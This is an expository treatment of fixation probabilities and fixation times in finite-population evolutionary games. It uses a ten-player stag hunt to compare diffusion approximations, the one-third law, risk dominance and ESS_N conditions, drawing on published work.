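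Chalub and Souza write the formula for coordination games in terms of the normal distribution. In the stag hunt, exp(φ) is a bell curve with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1/√(5Nw), cut off at 0 and 1. The estimated fixation probability from x is the share of the remaining area that lies to the left of x.

In a coexistence game u is negative, so the square root in ξ_j is imaginary. The formula still gives a real value, but evaluating it in code requires the imaginary error function (erfi).

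### Reasons for wanting a smooth curve

The bell curve narrows as the population grows, which makes the outcome more predictable. With w = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.316 for ten players and 0.032 for a thousand. If a population of a thousand starts with 46 percent stag hunters, that share is nearly two standard deviations above the equilibrium, so everyone ends up hunting stag about 97 percent of the time.

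A closed formula also shows how the answer depends on N and w. Assaf and Mobilia use a method from physics, the WKB approximation, which assumes that the differences ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j have an exponential form and solves for the exponent in powers of 1/N. For a lone stag hunter under the Fermi rule, their result becomes

ρ_A ≈ √(5w/(2πN)) × exp(w − 0.4Nw)

Each additional player therefore multiplies the chance of takeover by slightly less than exp(−0.4w), which is 0.92 when w = 0.2. The formula requires a large population and a w well above 1/N, but it is reasonably accurate even for ten players at w = 2, where it gives 0.00099, which is 13 percent too high.

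The shape of the potential can show which strategy is likely to take over even when the replicator equation predicts coexistence. Reversing the payoff advantage in the stag hunt puts A ahead by 2 − 5x, which gives a coexistence game with a stable mixture at 40 percent A. The potential is now a valley, 2.5Nw(x − 0.4)², with nearly all the area under exp(φ) at its two ends. With a hundred players and w = 0.2, the potential is 8 at x = 0 and 18 at x = 1, so the right end has far more area. Starting from the middle, A has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of eventually taking over. Chalub and Souza call this the near one-half law: in a large population where selection is weak but still outweighs chance, one strategy is almost certain to win a coexistence game unless the equilibrium is very close to one half.

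### Where the integral goes wrong

At w = 2, the stag hunt's parabola rises from −8 at x = 0 to −4.5 at x = 0.1, so exp(φ) grows 33-fold within the first cell. Most of the cell's area is near its right edge, and the average height is 51 percent above the height at the centre. But the area over all ten cells is correct to within 0.002 percent, because the integral is too large on the steep sides of the hill and too small near the top, and these errors nearly cancel. Almost all the error in ρ_A therefore comes from the first cell.

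This suggests a simple repair, which is to use the height at the centre for the first cell and the integral only for the total:

ρ_A ≈ exp(φ(1/(2N))) / (N × total area under exp(φ))

At w = 2 this gives 0.000873, which matches the exact answer to three significant figures.

There is also a quick way to estimate the error. If φ changes by δ across a cell and is roughly straight there, the average of exp(φ) exceeds its value at the centre by a factor of

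sinh(δ/2)/(δ/2) ≈ 1 + δ²/24

For the first cell, δ is 0.35 at w = 0.2 and 3.5 at w = 2. The formula predicts an error of 0.5% at w = 0.2 and 59% at w = 2, while the actual errors in ρ_A are 0.26% and 51%. The errors cancel when φ is a straight line across the whole range, because every cell is then wrong by the same factor.

Traulsen and colleagues give an error of order 1/N² for their formula, but this holds only if φ keeps the same shape as the population grows. That requires w to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Going from ten players at w = 0.2 to a hundred at w = 0.02 reduces the error in ρ_A from 0.26 percent to 0.004 percent. If w stays fixed, φ steepens as fast as the cells narrow, and δ for the first cell approaches 2w. The relative error for a lone stag hunter then approaches 0.7 percent at w = 0.2 and 81 percent at w = 2 as N grows. If players compare total payoffs, as in the 2006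 paper, a fixed w makes δ grow with N.

### Three recipes for the slope

Matching the mean and variance of a step under the Fermi rule does not strictly give a parabola. Let D = w(f_A − f_B). When the state changes, the mean step is tanh(D/2)/N, but there are two ways to measure the noise.

The standard diffusion approximation from genetics uses the average squared step. Every change moves one player, so that average is 1/N² and the slope is −2N tanh(D/2). The random differential equation in the 2006 paper gives the same slope, although the paper's error-function formula does not use it.

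Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz subtract the square of the mean step to get the variance, 4a₊a₋/N², where a₊ and a₋ are the probabilities of a gain and a loss. Under the Fermi rule, this makes the slope −N sinh(D). They then approximate the variance by 1/N², which restores the standard slope.

The parabola comes from a different method, which takes the logarithm of the backward-forward ratio γ. Its slope is N ln γ, or −ND under the Fermi rule. Assaf and Mobilia use this method, as do Chalub and Souza.

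The table applies all three to the stag hunt with ten players. The slopes are for x = 0.1, divided by N.

| Recipe | φ′/N | Slope, w = 0.2 | Slope, w = 2 | ρ_A, w = 0.2 | ρ_A, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | −2 tanh(D/2) | 0.298 | 1.81 | 0.0789 | 0.0056 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | −D | 0.300 | 3.00 | 0.0788 | 0.0013 |
| Variance proper | −sinh(D) | 0.305 | 10.02 | 0.0786 | 0.0000046 |
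| Exact sum | | | | 0.0786 | 0.00087 |

When D is small, 2 tanh(D/2) is about D − D³/12 and sinh(D) is about D + D³/6, so the recipes agree to first order. At w = 2, the standard diffusion gives a lone stag hunter more than six times the true chance of fixation, and the variance recipe gives about 1/190 of the true chance. The variance recipe is nearly exact at w = 0.2 by luck, because its slightly too steep slope offsets the error from integrating.

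The logarithm is the best choice because it makes φ rise by exactly ln γ_j from each cell's centre to the next, as the walk requires. The variance recipe also gives a slope that depends on whether one includes idle rounds, in which nobody switches, although these rounds have no effect on who wins. Including them shrinks the mean step and the mean squared step by the same factor, but shrinks the square of the mean by more.

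In *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (2009), Mobilia and Assaf tested a diffusion approximation on the Moran process with linear fitness. Their coordination game had 100 players and payoffs a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 3.8. At w = 0.1, the approximation was off by about 7 percent when A started rare. At w = 0.75, its errors were exponentially large. They concluded that the approximation is accurate only if w is much smaller than 1/√N.

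That condition is stricter than diffusion itself requires. Mobilia and Assaf also replaced the slope with a straight line through the equilibrium, and this causes an error in the exponent that grows like Nw². Without that step, the diffusion slope differs from the logarithm only by about D³/12 times N, so w needs to be much smaller than N^(−1/3). For a million players, the two limits are 0.001 and 0.01. (For the time a population takes to die out, the same diffusion slope can be badly wrong, as *Extinction times for birth-death processes* found.)

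### Proven bounds on the error

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz give no proof that the parabola is accurate, but Chalub and Souza had already proved error bounds for potentials of this kind in *Fixation in large populations*. Their bounds depend on

κ_N = 1 / (N × the largest absolute value of ln(T⁺/T⁻))

A small κ_N means selection is strong compared with chance. In the stag hunt, the logarithm is largest at x = 1, where it equals 3w, so κ_N is 1/6 at w = 0.2 and 1/60 at w = 2.

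Suppose that ln(T⁺/T⁻) has the same shape for every N and that κ_N is small. In a coordination game, where the potential is highest somewhere between 0 and 1, the error is at most a constant times 1/(N²κ_N). In a dominance or coexistence game, where the potential is highest at an end, the bound is a constant times 1/(N²κ_N²). If the shape changes with N, the bound has an additional term for the distance from the limiting shape. The smoothness requirement excludes the stronger-wins rule, because its ratio T⁺/T⁻ jumps at the equilibrium.

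In the July 2026 revision of *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza compare two versions of the Moran process, one with fitness 1 + ωψ and the other with fitness exp(ωψ). Here ψ depends on the strategy and the mix of strategies, and ω is a selection strength that shrinks as N grows. They also redefine κ_N by multiplying the old value by twice the largest difference in ψ between the strategies, which makes it approximately 2/(Nω). For the stag hunt, the new κ_N is 1 at w = 0.2 and 0.1 at w = 2, six times the old values.

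With linear fitness, the error is of order 1/(Nκ_N²). With exponential fitness, it is of order 1/(N²κ_N) if the potential is highest in the interior, and 1/(N²κ_N²) otherwise. For 10,000 players and κ_N = 0.1, the error is about 0.01 for linear fitness and 10⁻⁷ for exponential fitness with an interior peak, up to unknown constant factors.

Exponential fitness gives a smaller error than linear fitness because the logarithm of the fitness ratio is exactly ω(ψ_A − ψ_B). The slope is then correct in every state, and the only error comes from replacing sums with integrals. With linear fitness, the logarithm has additional terms of order ω². These are small in each state, but the potential adds them up over as many as N states, so the exponent can be off by about Nω² = 4/(Nκ_N²).

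The difference is visible even with ten players. At w = 0.2, the parabola estimates ρ_A as 0.0788 and ρ_B as 0.0323. The exact values are 0.0786 and 0.0320 with exponential fitness, but 0.0773 and 0.0452 with linear fitness. Rescaling the parabola for linear fitness with the new κ_N changes the estimates to 0.087 and 0.047. The estimate of ρ_B improves but that of ρ_A gets worse, because no parabola has the right shape for linear fitness.

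The same effect may explain a puzzling result in the revised paper. Chalub and Souza describe a four-player game whose potential is symmetric around x = ½, with two equal peaks. They expected a population that starts half A to end all A with probability ½. But when they computed the exact sum in Python and Julia, the answer approached zero as N grew. They attribute this to rounding errors and conclude that a good approximation can be more reliable than the exact formula.

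But under linear fitness the process isn't quite symmetric. If A is ahead by g in one state and behind by g in its mirror image, the logarithms of the fitness ratios are roughly ωg − ½ω²g² and −ωg − ½ω²g². The second-order terms both favour B. If ω shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, these terms add up to an advantage for B that grows with N, so the exact probability does approach zero and the smooth estimate of ½ is wrong. Running the same program with exponential fitness, which makes the symmetry exact, would distinguish between the two explanations.

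### Small errors in small probabilities

A bound on the absolute error is of little use when the probability is tiny. An error of 0.001 doesn't matter if the true value is 0.5, but it would more than double a true value of 0.0009. The table shows the absolute and relative errors for the stag hunt with ten players at w = 2.

| Stag hunters at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
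| Exact | 0.00087 | 0.0184 | 0.1479 | 0.5000 | 0.8521 |
| Parabola | 0.00132 | 0.0227 | 0.1586 | 0.5000 | 0.8413 |
| Absolute error | 0.0004 | 0.0043 | 0.0107 | 0.0000 | −0.0107 |
| Relative error | 51% | 23% | 7% | 0% | −1% |

On a graph from 0 to 1, the estimates for three and five stag hunters would look the worst. The estimate for a single stag hunter would look almost exactly right, even though its relative error is by far the largest.

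Chalub and Souza also bound the relative error. If κ_N approaches a positive number as N grows and the shape of ln(T⁺/T⁻) converges quickly enough, the relative error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N from every starting point. If κ_N shrinks to zero, as it does when w is fixed, this rate is guaranteed only for starting points where the estimated probability is at least 1/N. For smaller probabilities, the theorem shows only that the estimate is exponentially small exactly when the true value is. With ten players and w = 2, the threshold of 0.1 falls between two and three stag hunters.

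Both 0.00087 and 0.00132 are far below the neutral 0.1, so either value shows that selection opposes a lone stag hunter. The error matters more when comparing the probabilities of two rare events. At w = 2, ρ_A is exactly e⁹ (about 8,100) times as large as ρ_B, but the parabola gives a ratio of only about 4,600 because it overestimates ρ_B by a larger factor than ρ_A.

### Choosing between the sum and the estimate

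The exact sum, computed with logarithms, is the better choice when the population size, game and copying rule are known and only one player switches at a time. It is rarely slow enough to justify an approximation. The smooth estimate is useful for finding how the fixation probability depends on N and w, for seeing the shape of a game, and for processes that have no exact sum.

The logarithm of the backward-forward ratio is the better starting point for the estimate, with the mean and variance of a step as a fallback if it isn't available. The integral's error depends on δ, the change in φ across the cell next to the relevant end, which is the first cell for ρ_A and the last for ρ_B. If |δ| is below 0.5, the integral adds an error of about 1 percent or less. The error is about 4 percent at |δ| = 1, and beyond that it is better to use the height at the cell's centre, as in the repair above,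 or to return to the sum.

It also helps to compare the estimate with the exact sum in at least one case. The best test uses the strongest selection of interest, because almost any method looks good when selection is weak, and compares the single-mutant probabilities as ratios rather than on a graph. Where there is no exact sum, simulations can replace it if they include enough takeovers. If the estimate is so close to 1/N that its likely error could change the conclusion, only the exact sum can settle the question.

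## Deciding whether selection favours a strategy

In the ten-player stag hunt, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.079 and a lone hare hunter with probability 0.032. Whether selection favours hunting stag depends on what we compare these probabilities with.

Selection favours the replacement of B by A if ρ_A is greater than 1/N, the fixation probability of a neutral mutant. A second test compares ρ_A with ρ_B. Traulsen and Hauert explain that if new mutants appear only rarely, the population is nearly always all A or all B, and it spends more time as all A if ρ_A is greater than ρ_B. In the stag hunt, ρ_A is 2.46 times ρ_B, so such a population would hunt stag about 71 percent of the time.

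The two comparisons disagree here. Stag beats hare on the second, since a lone stag hunter is more likely to take over a population of hare hunters than the reverse. But both probabilities are below 0.1, the value under neutral drift, so selection opposes a lone mutant of either kind. Researchers continue to report both criteria, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* derives a separate condition for each.

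### The two conditions of ESS_N

In the classical theory, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that a small group of mutants cannot invade in an infinite population. Nowak and colleagues proposed a version for a population of size N. Strategy B is an ESS_N if

- a single A-player among N − 1 B-players earns less than they do, and
- ρ_A < 1/N.

Hunting hare and hunting stag both meet the two conditions, so both strategies are ESS_N. In a population of hare hunters, a lone stag hunter earns 0.5 while the others earn 2, and it takes over with probability 0.079. In a population of stag hunters, a lone hare hunter earns 2 while the others earn 4.5, and it takes over with probability 0.032.

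The first condition matters mainly in coexistence games. Reversing the payoff advantage in the stag hunt produces such a game, where a lone A-player is ahead by 1.5 and A falls behind above x = 0.4. Under the Fermi rule with w = 2, the lone A-player takes over about once in 8,200 attempts. B therefore easily meets the second condition, but it is not stable, because A spreads whenever it is rare.

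In a coordination game, the second condition implies the first. If a lone A-player were not behind, A would be ahead in every later state, and ρ_A would be above 1/N. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz also state that the first condition always holds in coordination games, but this is true only if x* is greater than 1/N.

The two conditions, applied to both strategies, give sixteen conceivable combinations. Taylor and colleagues showed in 2004 that only eight can occur in the Moran process, and Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018) gave a simpler proof in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*. The N differences ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j explain why. They add up to one, so their average is 1/N. The first is ρ_A and the last is ρ_B. In a coordination game the differences rise and then fall, so the smallest is at one of the ends, and at least one of ρ_A and ρ_B is below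 1/N. In a coexistence game they fall and then rise, so at least one of the two is above 1/N. When one strategy dominates, the differences change in only one direction, so exactly one of the two is above 1/N. That allows three combinations for coordination, three for coexistence and two for dominance.

### Averages of the potential

The potential function gives a way to check the second condition by looking at a curve. ρ_A is the area under e^φ over the first cell divided by the area over the whole interval. Since the first cell has width 1/N, ρ_A is below 1/N exactly when

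average of e^φ over the first cell < average of e^φ over the whole interval

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz call this the mean-exponential-potential law. It holds at any strength of selection, provided φ is an exact potential. For the stag hunt's step potential, e^φ is 1 on the first cell, 0.407 on the last, and 1.272 on average. Both end values are below the average, so selection opposes both mutants.

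When selection is weak, φ varies so little that e^φ is nearly 1 + φ, after a shift that makes φ small. The exponentials then drop out, leaving the mean-potential law:

average of φ over the first cell < average of φ over the whole interval

In a large population, the left side is φ(0). For the stag hunt, the heights are 0 on the first cell and −0.9 on the last, and their average is 0.15, so the conclusions are the same as before.

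The same approximation also estimates the probabilities themselves, but poorly in this case. It gives a tolerable ρ_A ≈ 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.15) = 0.085, but ρ_B ≈ 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 − 0.15) = −0.005, and a probability can't be negative. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz require w to be much smaller than 1/N, and here w = 0.2 is twice 1/N.

### The one-third law

For rules that respond in proportion to the payoff difference, the potential is close to a parabola:

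φ(x) = −(C/2)(x − x*)²

In a coordination game C is positive, and it grows with N and w. At the left end φ(0) = −(C/2)(x*)². The average over the interval is −(C/2)((x*)² − x* + 1/3). The mean-potential law says that selection opposes a lone A-player if the first is smaller than the second, and after cancelling this becomes

x* > 1/3

This is the one-third law, which Nowak and colleagues discovered in 2004. In a large population under weak selection, a lone mutant does better than a neutral one if its strategy needs less than a third of the population to break even. (The preprint by Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz misprints φ(0) as −(C/6)(x*)³. With that value the condition would be (x* − 1)³ > 0, which no equilibrium between 0 and 1 can satisfy.)

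Selection favours A if a + 2b > c + 2d, which means that A has a higher payoff than B when one player in three uses A.

The number comes from how often a walk that starts with one A-player visits each state. To first order in w, the exact sum under the Fermi rule is

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × sum of (N − j)(f_A − f_B) over j = 1, …, N − 1

Each state's payoff advantage therefore has weight N − j. A neutral walk from j = 1 makes 2(N − j)/N changes from state j on average. With ten players that is 1.8 changes from j = 1 but only 0.2 from j = 9, because most attempts fail early. The payoffs in the early states matter more because the mutants spend more of their attempts there. With these weights, the average fraction of A-players is

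(N + 1)/(3N)

which approaches one third as N grows. Since the payoff advantage is a straight line in x, its weighted average is the advantage at this point. Traulsen and Hauert give the same intuition: during an invasion, the invader meets its own type about one third of the time and the other type two thirds of the time.

For ten players the threshold is 11/30, or 0.367. The stag hunt's equilibrium is slightly above this, at 0.4, so selection opposes a lone stag hunter. If hunting hare earned 1.8 instead of 2, the equilibrium would be at 0.36 and sufficiently weak selection would favour stag.

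### Leaving out self-play

The threshold (N + 1)/(3N) assumes that players can draw themselves as opponents. In payoffs, it says that weak selection favours A if

a(N + 1) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 1)

Without self-play, the same weights give the inequality that Nowak and colleagues published:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

Excluding self-play lowers only the weights of a and d, by 3 each, because these are the payoffs from meeting one's own type. The effect is large in a small population. With ten players, selection favours a lone stag hunter only if the hare payoff is below 1.83 with self-play, or 1.48 without it.

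Nowak and colleagues applied the inequality to tit-for-tat in a population of players who always defect. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, weak selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player among three players only if each encounter lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average. The threshold is 6.75 rounds with four players and 3 in a large population.

In very small populations, the classical ESS criterion can identify the wrong strategy. With one A-player and one B-player, each can only meet the other, so A is favoured if b > c, whatever the values of a and d. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which B dominates A, yet only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17. Both strategies are ESS_N from 18 to 21, and only B is from 22 onwards. In another example, both strategies are classical ESS, but only B is an ESS_N in populations of up to 12, and only A is in populations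 of 53 or more.

### A different threshold for "stronger wins"

Under the stronger-wins rule the potential is a tent, −(N ln κ)|x − x*|, where κ = (1 + w)/(1 − w). Its height at zero is −(N ln κ)x*, and its average is −(N ln κ)((x*)² + (1 − x*)²)/2. The mean-potential law then gives 2(x*)² − 4x* + 1 < 0, so selection opposes a lone A-player if

x* > 1 − √(1/2) ≈ 0.293

Selection would therefore favour a strategy whose equilibrium is at 0.31 if players respond to the size of the payoff difference, but not if they respond only to its sign. A lone mutant has small disadvantages in many states at first, and large advantages later if it spreads. Under Stronger wins, all these differences count equally, so the later advantages help the mutant less.

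For a finite population, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz derive the threshold 1 − √(1/2 − 1/(2N)), which is 0.329 for ten players. The formula comes from the tent, so it is reliable only when Nx* is a whole number. For any x* strictly between 0.3 and 0.4, A is behind in states 1 to 3, whose weights are 9, 8 and 7, and ahead in states 4 to 9, whose weights total 21. The disadvantages therefore outweigh the advantages by 24 to 21. At x* = 0.3, state 3 is a tie, and the advantages outweigh the disadvantages by 21 to 17. Selection therefore stops favouring A as soon as x* rises above 0.3, rather than at 0.329.

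### How much the copying rule matters

The one-third law holds for many copying rules besides the linear one. In 2010, Wu and colleagues studied all rules in which the copying probability is a smooth function g(wΔ) of the payoff difference Δ times the selection strength w. To first order in w, the fixation probability depends on the rule only through 2g′(0)/g(0), which measures how steeply copying responds to a small payoff difference. At this order, changing the rule only rescales w, so it cannot change the sign of selection's effect. The Moran process has the same first-order term, with the slope of the fitness function in place of 2g′(0)/g(0).

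Pairwise comparison rules agree to second order if their first-order terms match. Swapping the two players turns γ into 1/γ, so ln γ changes sign when Δ does and contains only odd powers of w. The next difference between the rules is therefore of order w³. Moran processes already differ at second order, where the result depends on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoffs themselves as well as their differences. Exponential fitness is an exception because it gives the same ratios as the Fermi rule.

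This result does not apply to the "stronger wins" rule, because its copying probability jumps at Δ = 0. The rule therefore has no slope there to rescale, and it never becomes approximately linear, however small w is.

Smoothness alone isn't enough either. Wu and colleagues give the counterexample 1/(1 + exp(−(wΔ)³)), which is smooth but completely flat at Δ = 0. Its first effect on the fixation probability is of order w³. In a large population, the threshold that follows from their formula is the solution of

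1 − 5x* + 10(x*)² − 10(x*)³ = 0

which is about 0.377. This rule gives extra weight to large payoff differences, and in a coordination game with a low equilibrium the largest differences are the advantages A enjoys when it is common. The threshold is therefore higher than one third, just as it is lower under stronger wins.

Chalub and Souza put the general condition in one line. If θ(x) is the shape that ln(T⁺/T⁻) approaches in a large population, then nearly neutral selection opposes a lone A-player in a coordination game when

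∫₀¹ (1 − x) θ(x) dx < 0

The factor 1 − x is the continuous form of the weight N − j. A linear θ gives one third, and a cubic θ gives 0.377.

### Risk dominance at any strength of selection

Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B is simpler, because their ratio involves every state equally. Under the Fermi rule,

ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(w × sum of (f_A − f_B) over j = 1, …, N − 1)

The average of x over these states is 1/2, so the sum equals (N − 1)(a − b − c + d)(1/2 − x*). In a coordination game, this sum is positive when x* < 1/2, so A has the higher fixation probability exactly when it is risk dominant, whatever the values of N and w. Selection strength changes only the size of the ratio. In the stag hunt, the sum is 4.5, so the ratio is e^(0.9) = 2.46 at w = 0.2 and e⁹ at w = 2.

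Without self-play, the condition becomes N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d), which approaches the same rule for large N. The stag hunt satisfies this condition, with 10 on the left side and 6 on the right, and ρ_A is still 1.49 times ρ_B.

Comparing ρ_B with 1/N gives the weight j to state j, because a lone B-player starts from the other end. The relevant average of x is then about two thirds. Traulsen and Hauert combine the three comparisons into four cases for coordination games, which hold for large populations under weak selection:

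| Equilibrium | Lone A-player | Lone B-player | Higher fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x* < 1/3 | favoured | opposed | A |
| 1/3 < x* < 1/2 | opposed | opposed | A |
| 1/2 < x* < 2/3 | opposed | opposed | B |
| x* > 2/3 | opposed | favoured | B |

The stag hunt is in the second row. Whether selection favours A depends on which comparison is meant when the equilibrium is between one third and one half. The same is true of B when the equilibrium is between one half and two thirds.

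### When selection is not weak

Under the Fermi rule, if weak selection opposes a mutant, then selection of any strength opposes it. The one-third law can therefore be used at any value of w to conclude that selection opposes a mutant, but not that selection favours it. Weak selection opposes a mutant when the average of the step potential φ is above its height on the first cell. This remains true when w changes, because all the heights are multiplied by the same factor. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the average of e^φ is also above e^φ on the first cell, and selection opposes the mutant. Nowak and colleagues rely on the same implication for the Moran process.

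A strategy that selection favours when weak may not be favoured when selection is stronger. Suppose that hunting hare earns 1.75, which puts the equilibrium at 0.35, below the ten-player threshold of 0.367. At w = 0.1 a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.1002, just above the neutral value of 0.1, so selection narrowly favours stag hunting. It stops doing so at about w = 0.11, and at w = 0.2 the probability is 0.0949.

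Increasing the population has a similar effect. If hunting hare earns 1.25, the equilibrium is at 0.25, which is below one third. At w = 0.2, selection favours a lone stag hunter in populations of up to 32 and opposes it in larger ones. The hill in the potential grows in proportion to N, until a walk that starts from one stag hunter has little chance of crossing it.

Chalub and Souza calculated how the threshold falls as selection strengthens in a population of 10,000. They describe the strength of selection by the variance of the bell curve e^φ, which is 1/(5Nw) for the stag hunt. The threshold is one third when the variance is very large, still above 0.15 when the variance is about 1, about 0.03 at 10⁻⁴ (w = 0.2 in the stag hunt), and about 0.0035 at 10⁻⁶.

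Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, took these two limits in different orders for the Moran process. If selection first becomes weak and the population then becomes large, the one-third law holds. If the population becomes large first, a lone mutant in a coordination game is never more likely to fix than a neutral one, wherever the equilibrium is. The condition for ρ_A > ρ_B is a + b > c + d in both orders.

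The order of the two limits changes the size of selection's effect even when it doesn't change whether selection favours a strategy. For a mutant with a small constant fitness advantage s, Sample and Allen obtain a fixation probability of about 1/N + s/2 if selection becomes weak first, and about s if the population becomes large first.

Souza and colleagues reached a compatible result by keeping w fixed and letting N grow. Apart from borderline games, only five of the eight possible combinations remain. The three that disappear are the two in which selection favours one of the mutants in a coordination game and the one in which it favours both in a coexistence game.

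A paper that uses the one-third law should therefore state that wN is small, not just that w is small. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* specifies that wN approaches zero. For the ten-player stag hunt at w = 0.2, wN is 2, and the law gives the right answer only because it predicts that selection opposes the strategy, a prediction that is reliable even when wN is not small.

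### More players and more strategies

With more than two players in each game, the payoff advantage can curve and cross zero several times. The weights N − j still apply under weak selection. Suppose n players meet at a time, and let a_k and b_k be the payoffs of A and B when k of the other n − 1 players use A. Chalub and Souza's integral then opposes a lone A-player in a large population if

sum of (n − k)a_k < sum of (n − k)b_k, over k = 0, …, n − 1

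(Their preprint prints the inequality the wrong way round, as one can check by setting n = 2, which should give the one-third law.)

In the three-player game of Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz, A is ahead only when one or nine of the ten players use it. A is the only pure strategy that is an ESS, but the population has no ESS_N. A lone B-player earns 0.22 less than the A-players, so A meets the first condition of ESS_N. With two B-players, however, B is ahead by 2.72, and its advantage grows until half the population uses B. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.1, a lone B-player takes over with probability 0.26, so A fails the second condition. B fails the first condition because a lone A-player earns 0.22 more than the nine B-players.

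In a two-player game with self-play, if at least one strategy is a classical ESS, any strategy whose fixation probability exceeds 1/N also has a higher fixation probability than the other strategy. In a coordination game, at least one of the fixation probabilities ρ_A and ρ_B is below 1/N, so if the other exceeds 1/N, it is also the larger of the two. If one strategy dominates, its fixation probability is both above 1/N and higher than the other's.

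Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether the ranking of strategies under weak selection still holds when selection is stronger. They ranked strategies by the share of time a population with rare mutations spends using each one. For two strategies, this means comparing ρ_A with ρ_B.

In two-player games with two strategies, the ranking of ρ_A and ρ_B is the same at every w under any pairwise comparison rule in which a larger payoff advantage always makes imitation more likely. The payoff advantage is linear in j, so its values in states j and N − j have the same sum for every j. If that sum is positive, each pair of states also makes a positive total contribution to ln(ρ_A/ρ_B). In the Moran process with linear fitness and some negative payoffs, however, the ranking can change as w approaches its maximum.

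In three-player games the advantage is no longer linear, so the argument fails. The Fermi rule still preserves the ranking, because ln γ is exactly proportional to the payoff difference and w only rescales the sum. But Wu and colleagues found a three-player game in which the ranking changes with w under a rule based on the error function, even though its curve looks much like the Fermi curve.

With three or more strategies, the ranking can change with w even under the Fermi rule. The time spent using each strategy depends on the fixation probabilities for every pair, and these change with w at different rates. The researchers drew random payoffs for two-player games with three strategies, and the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games. The proportion rose rapidly with the number of strategies. They also proved that there are three-strategy games in which all strategies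 are equally common under both very weak and very strong selection, but not in between, so checking the two extremes is not enough.

One example is a public goods game, in which players may contribute to a common pool that everyone shares. Cooperators contribute, defectors do not, and punishers contribute and also pay to fine the defectors. The population spends the most time punishing under weak selection and defecting under moderate selection.

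## How long fixation takes

Suppose 100 players play the reversed stag hunt, the coexistence game in which A is ahead by 2 − 5x, under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2. A lone A-player takes over about once in 45,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a neutral mutant. But in about three attempts out of ten, A spreads to roughly 40 percent of the population and stays near that level for an average of 1.8 million rounds. The fixation probability is correct, but an observer of such a population would see a stable mixture and would probably never see fixation.

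### Counting rounds

Let t_j be the average number of rounds until the population is all A or all B, starting from j A-players. Each round that passes must bring the expected end one round closer on average, so

T⁺_j (t_(j+1) − t_j) = T⁻_j (t_j − t_(j−1)) − 1

Apart from the −1, this is the recursion for the fixation probability. The end values are now t_0 = t_N = 0. Dividing by T⁺_j gives

t_(j+1) − t_j = γ_j (t_j − t_(j−1)) − 1/T⁺_j

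Traulsen and Hauert iterate this into a double sum. For a single mutant, adding the terms in a different order leaves a single sum:

t_1 = sum of (1 − ρ_k) / (T⁺_k P_k) over k = 1, …, N − 1

Term k is the average number of rounds the population spends with exactly k A-players. The formula contains T⁺_k itself as well as the ratios γ_k, so rounds in which nobody switches now count.

The average over all runs mixes quick failures with slow successes. To time only the runs that A wins, let t^A_j be their average length and multiply it by ρ_j. The product obeys the same recursion with ρ_j in place of the 1, because a round counts only if A goes on to win. The result is

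t^A_1 = sum of ρ_k(1 − ρ_k) / (ρ_1 T⁺_k P_k)

In the neutral case T⁺_j = T⁻_j = j(N − j)/(2N²), every P_k is 1 and ρ_k = k/N. The terms of the first sum become 2N/k, and those of the second all become 2N:

t_1 = 2N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

t^A_1 = 2N(N − 1)

With ten players, a neutral mutant takes over or disappears after about 57 rounds on average. The average is 180 rounds if it takes over and 43 if it disappears. The 43-round average is not typical of failures, because half of all neutral mutants disappear at the first change, which comes after 11 rounds on average.

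The table compares four games with ten players, all under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2 and starting from one A-player.

| Advantage of A | ρ_A | Rounds to either end | If A wins | If A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 0.100 | 57 | 180 | 43 |
| 5x − 2 (stag hunt) | 0.079 | 38 | 139 | 30 |
| 2 − 5x (coexistence) | 0.103 | 91 | 245 | 74 |
| 1.1 − x (A dominates) | 0.181 | 71 | 187 | 45 |

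The neutral and coexistence games have almost the same fixation probability, but an A-player that reaches fixation takes 36 percent longer to do so in the coexistence game. A stag hunter is less likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant, but does so faster when it succeeds.

### The same time from either side

A lone stag hunter is more than twice as likely to take over as a lone hare hunter, but when they succeed, both take 139 rounds on average. Antal and Scheuring proved that the two average times are equal in every game, and more generally in every walk that moves one step at a time and can go either way from each mixed state.

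The formula for t^A_1 stays the same when the names of the strategies are swapped. The swap turns ρ_k into 1 − ρ_k, which leaves the numerator unchanged. It also turns the denominator, T⁺_k(ρ_(k+1) − ρ_k), into T⁻_k(ρ_k − ρ_(k−1)), and these two are equal by the recursion for ρ.

Antal and Scheuring also give a more direct argument. Any path from one A-player to all A can be reversed to run from N − 1 A-players down to one, with a final step to zero. The original path crosses each gap upwards once more than downwards, and the reversed path does the opposite. The probabilities of the two paths therefore differ by a factor of P_(N−1), whatever detours they take. Since every path and its reversal have the same length, the whole distribution of winning times, not just the average, is the same from both starting points.

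The result applies to lone mutants and need not hold for larger starting groups. For example, two stag hunters among eight hare hunters may take a different amount of time to win than two hare hunters among eight stag hunters. If the odds are the same in all states, however, the times match for every starting number.

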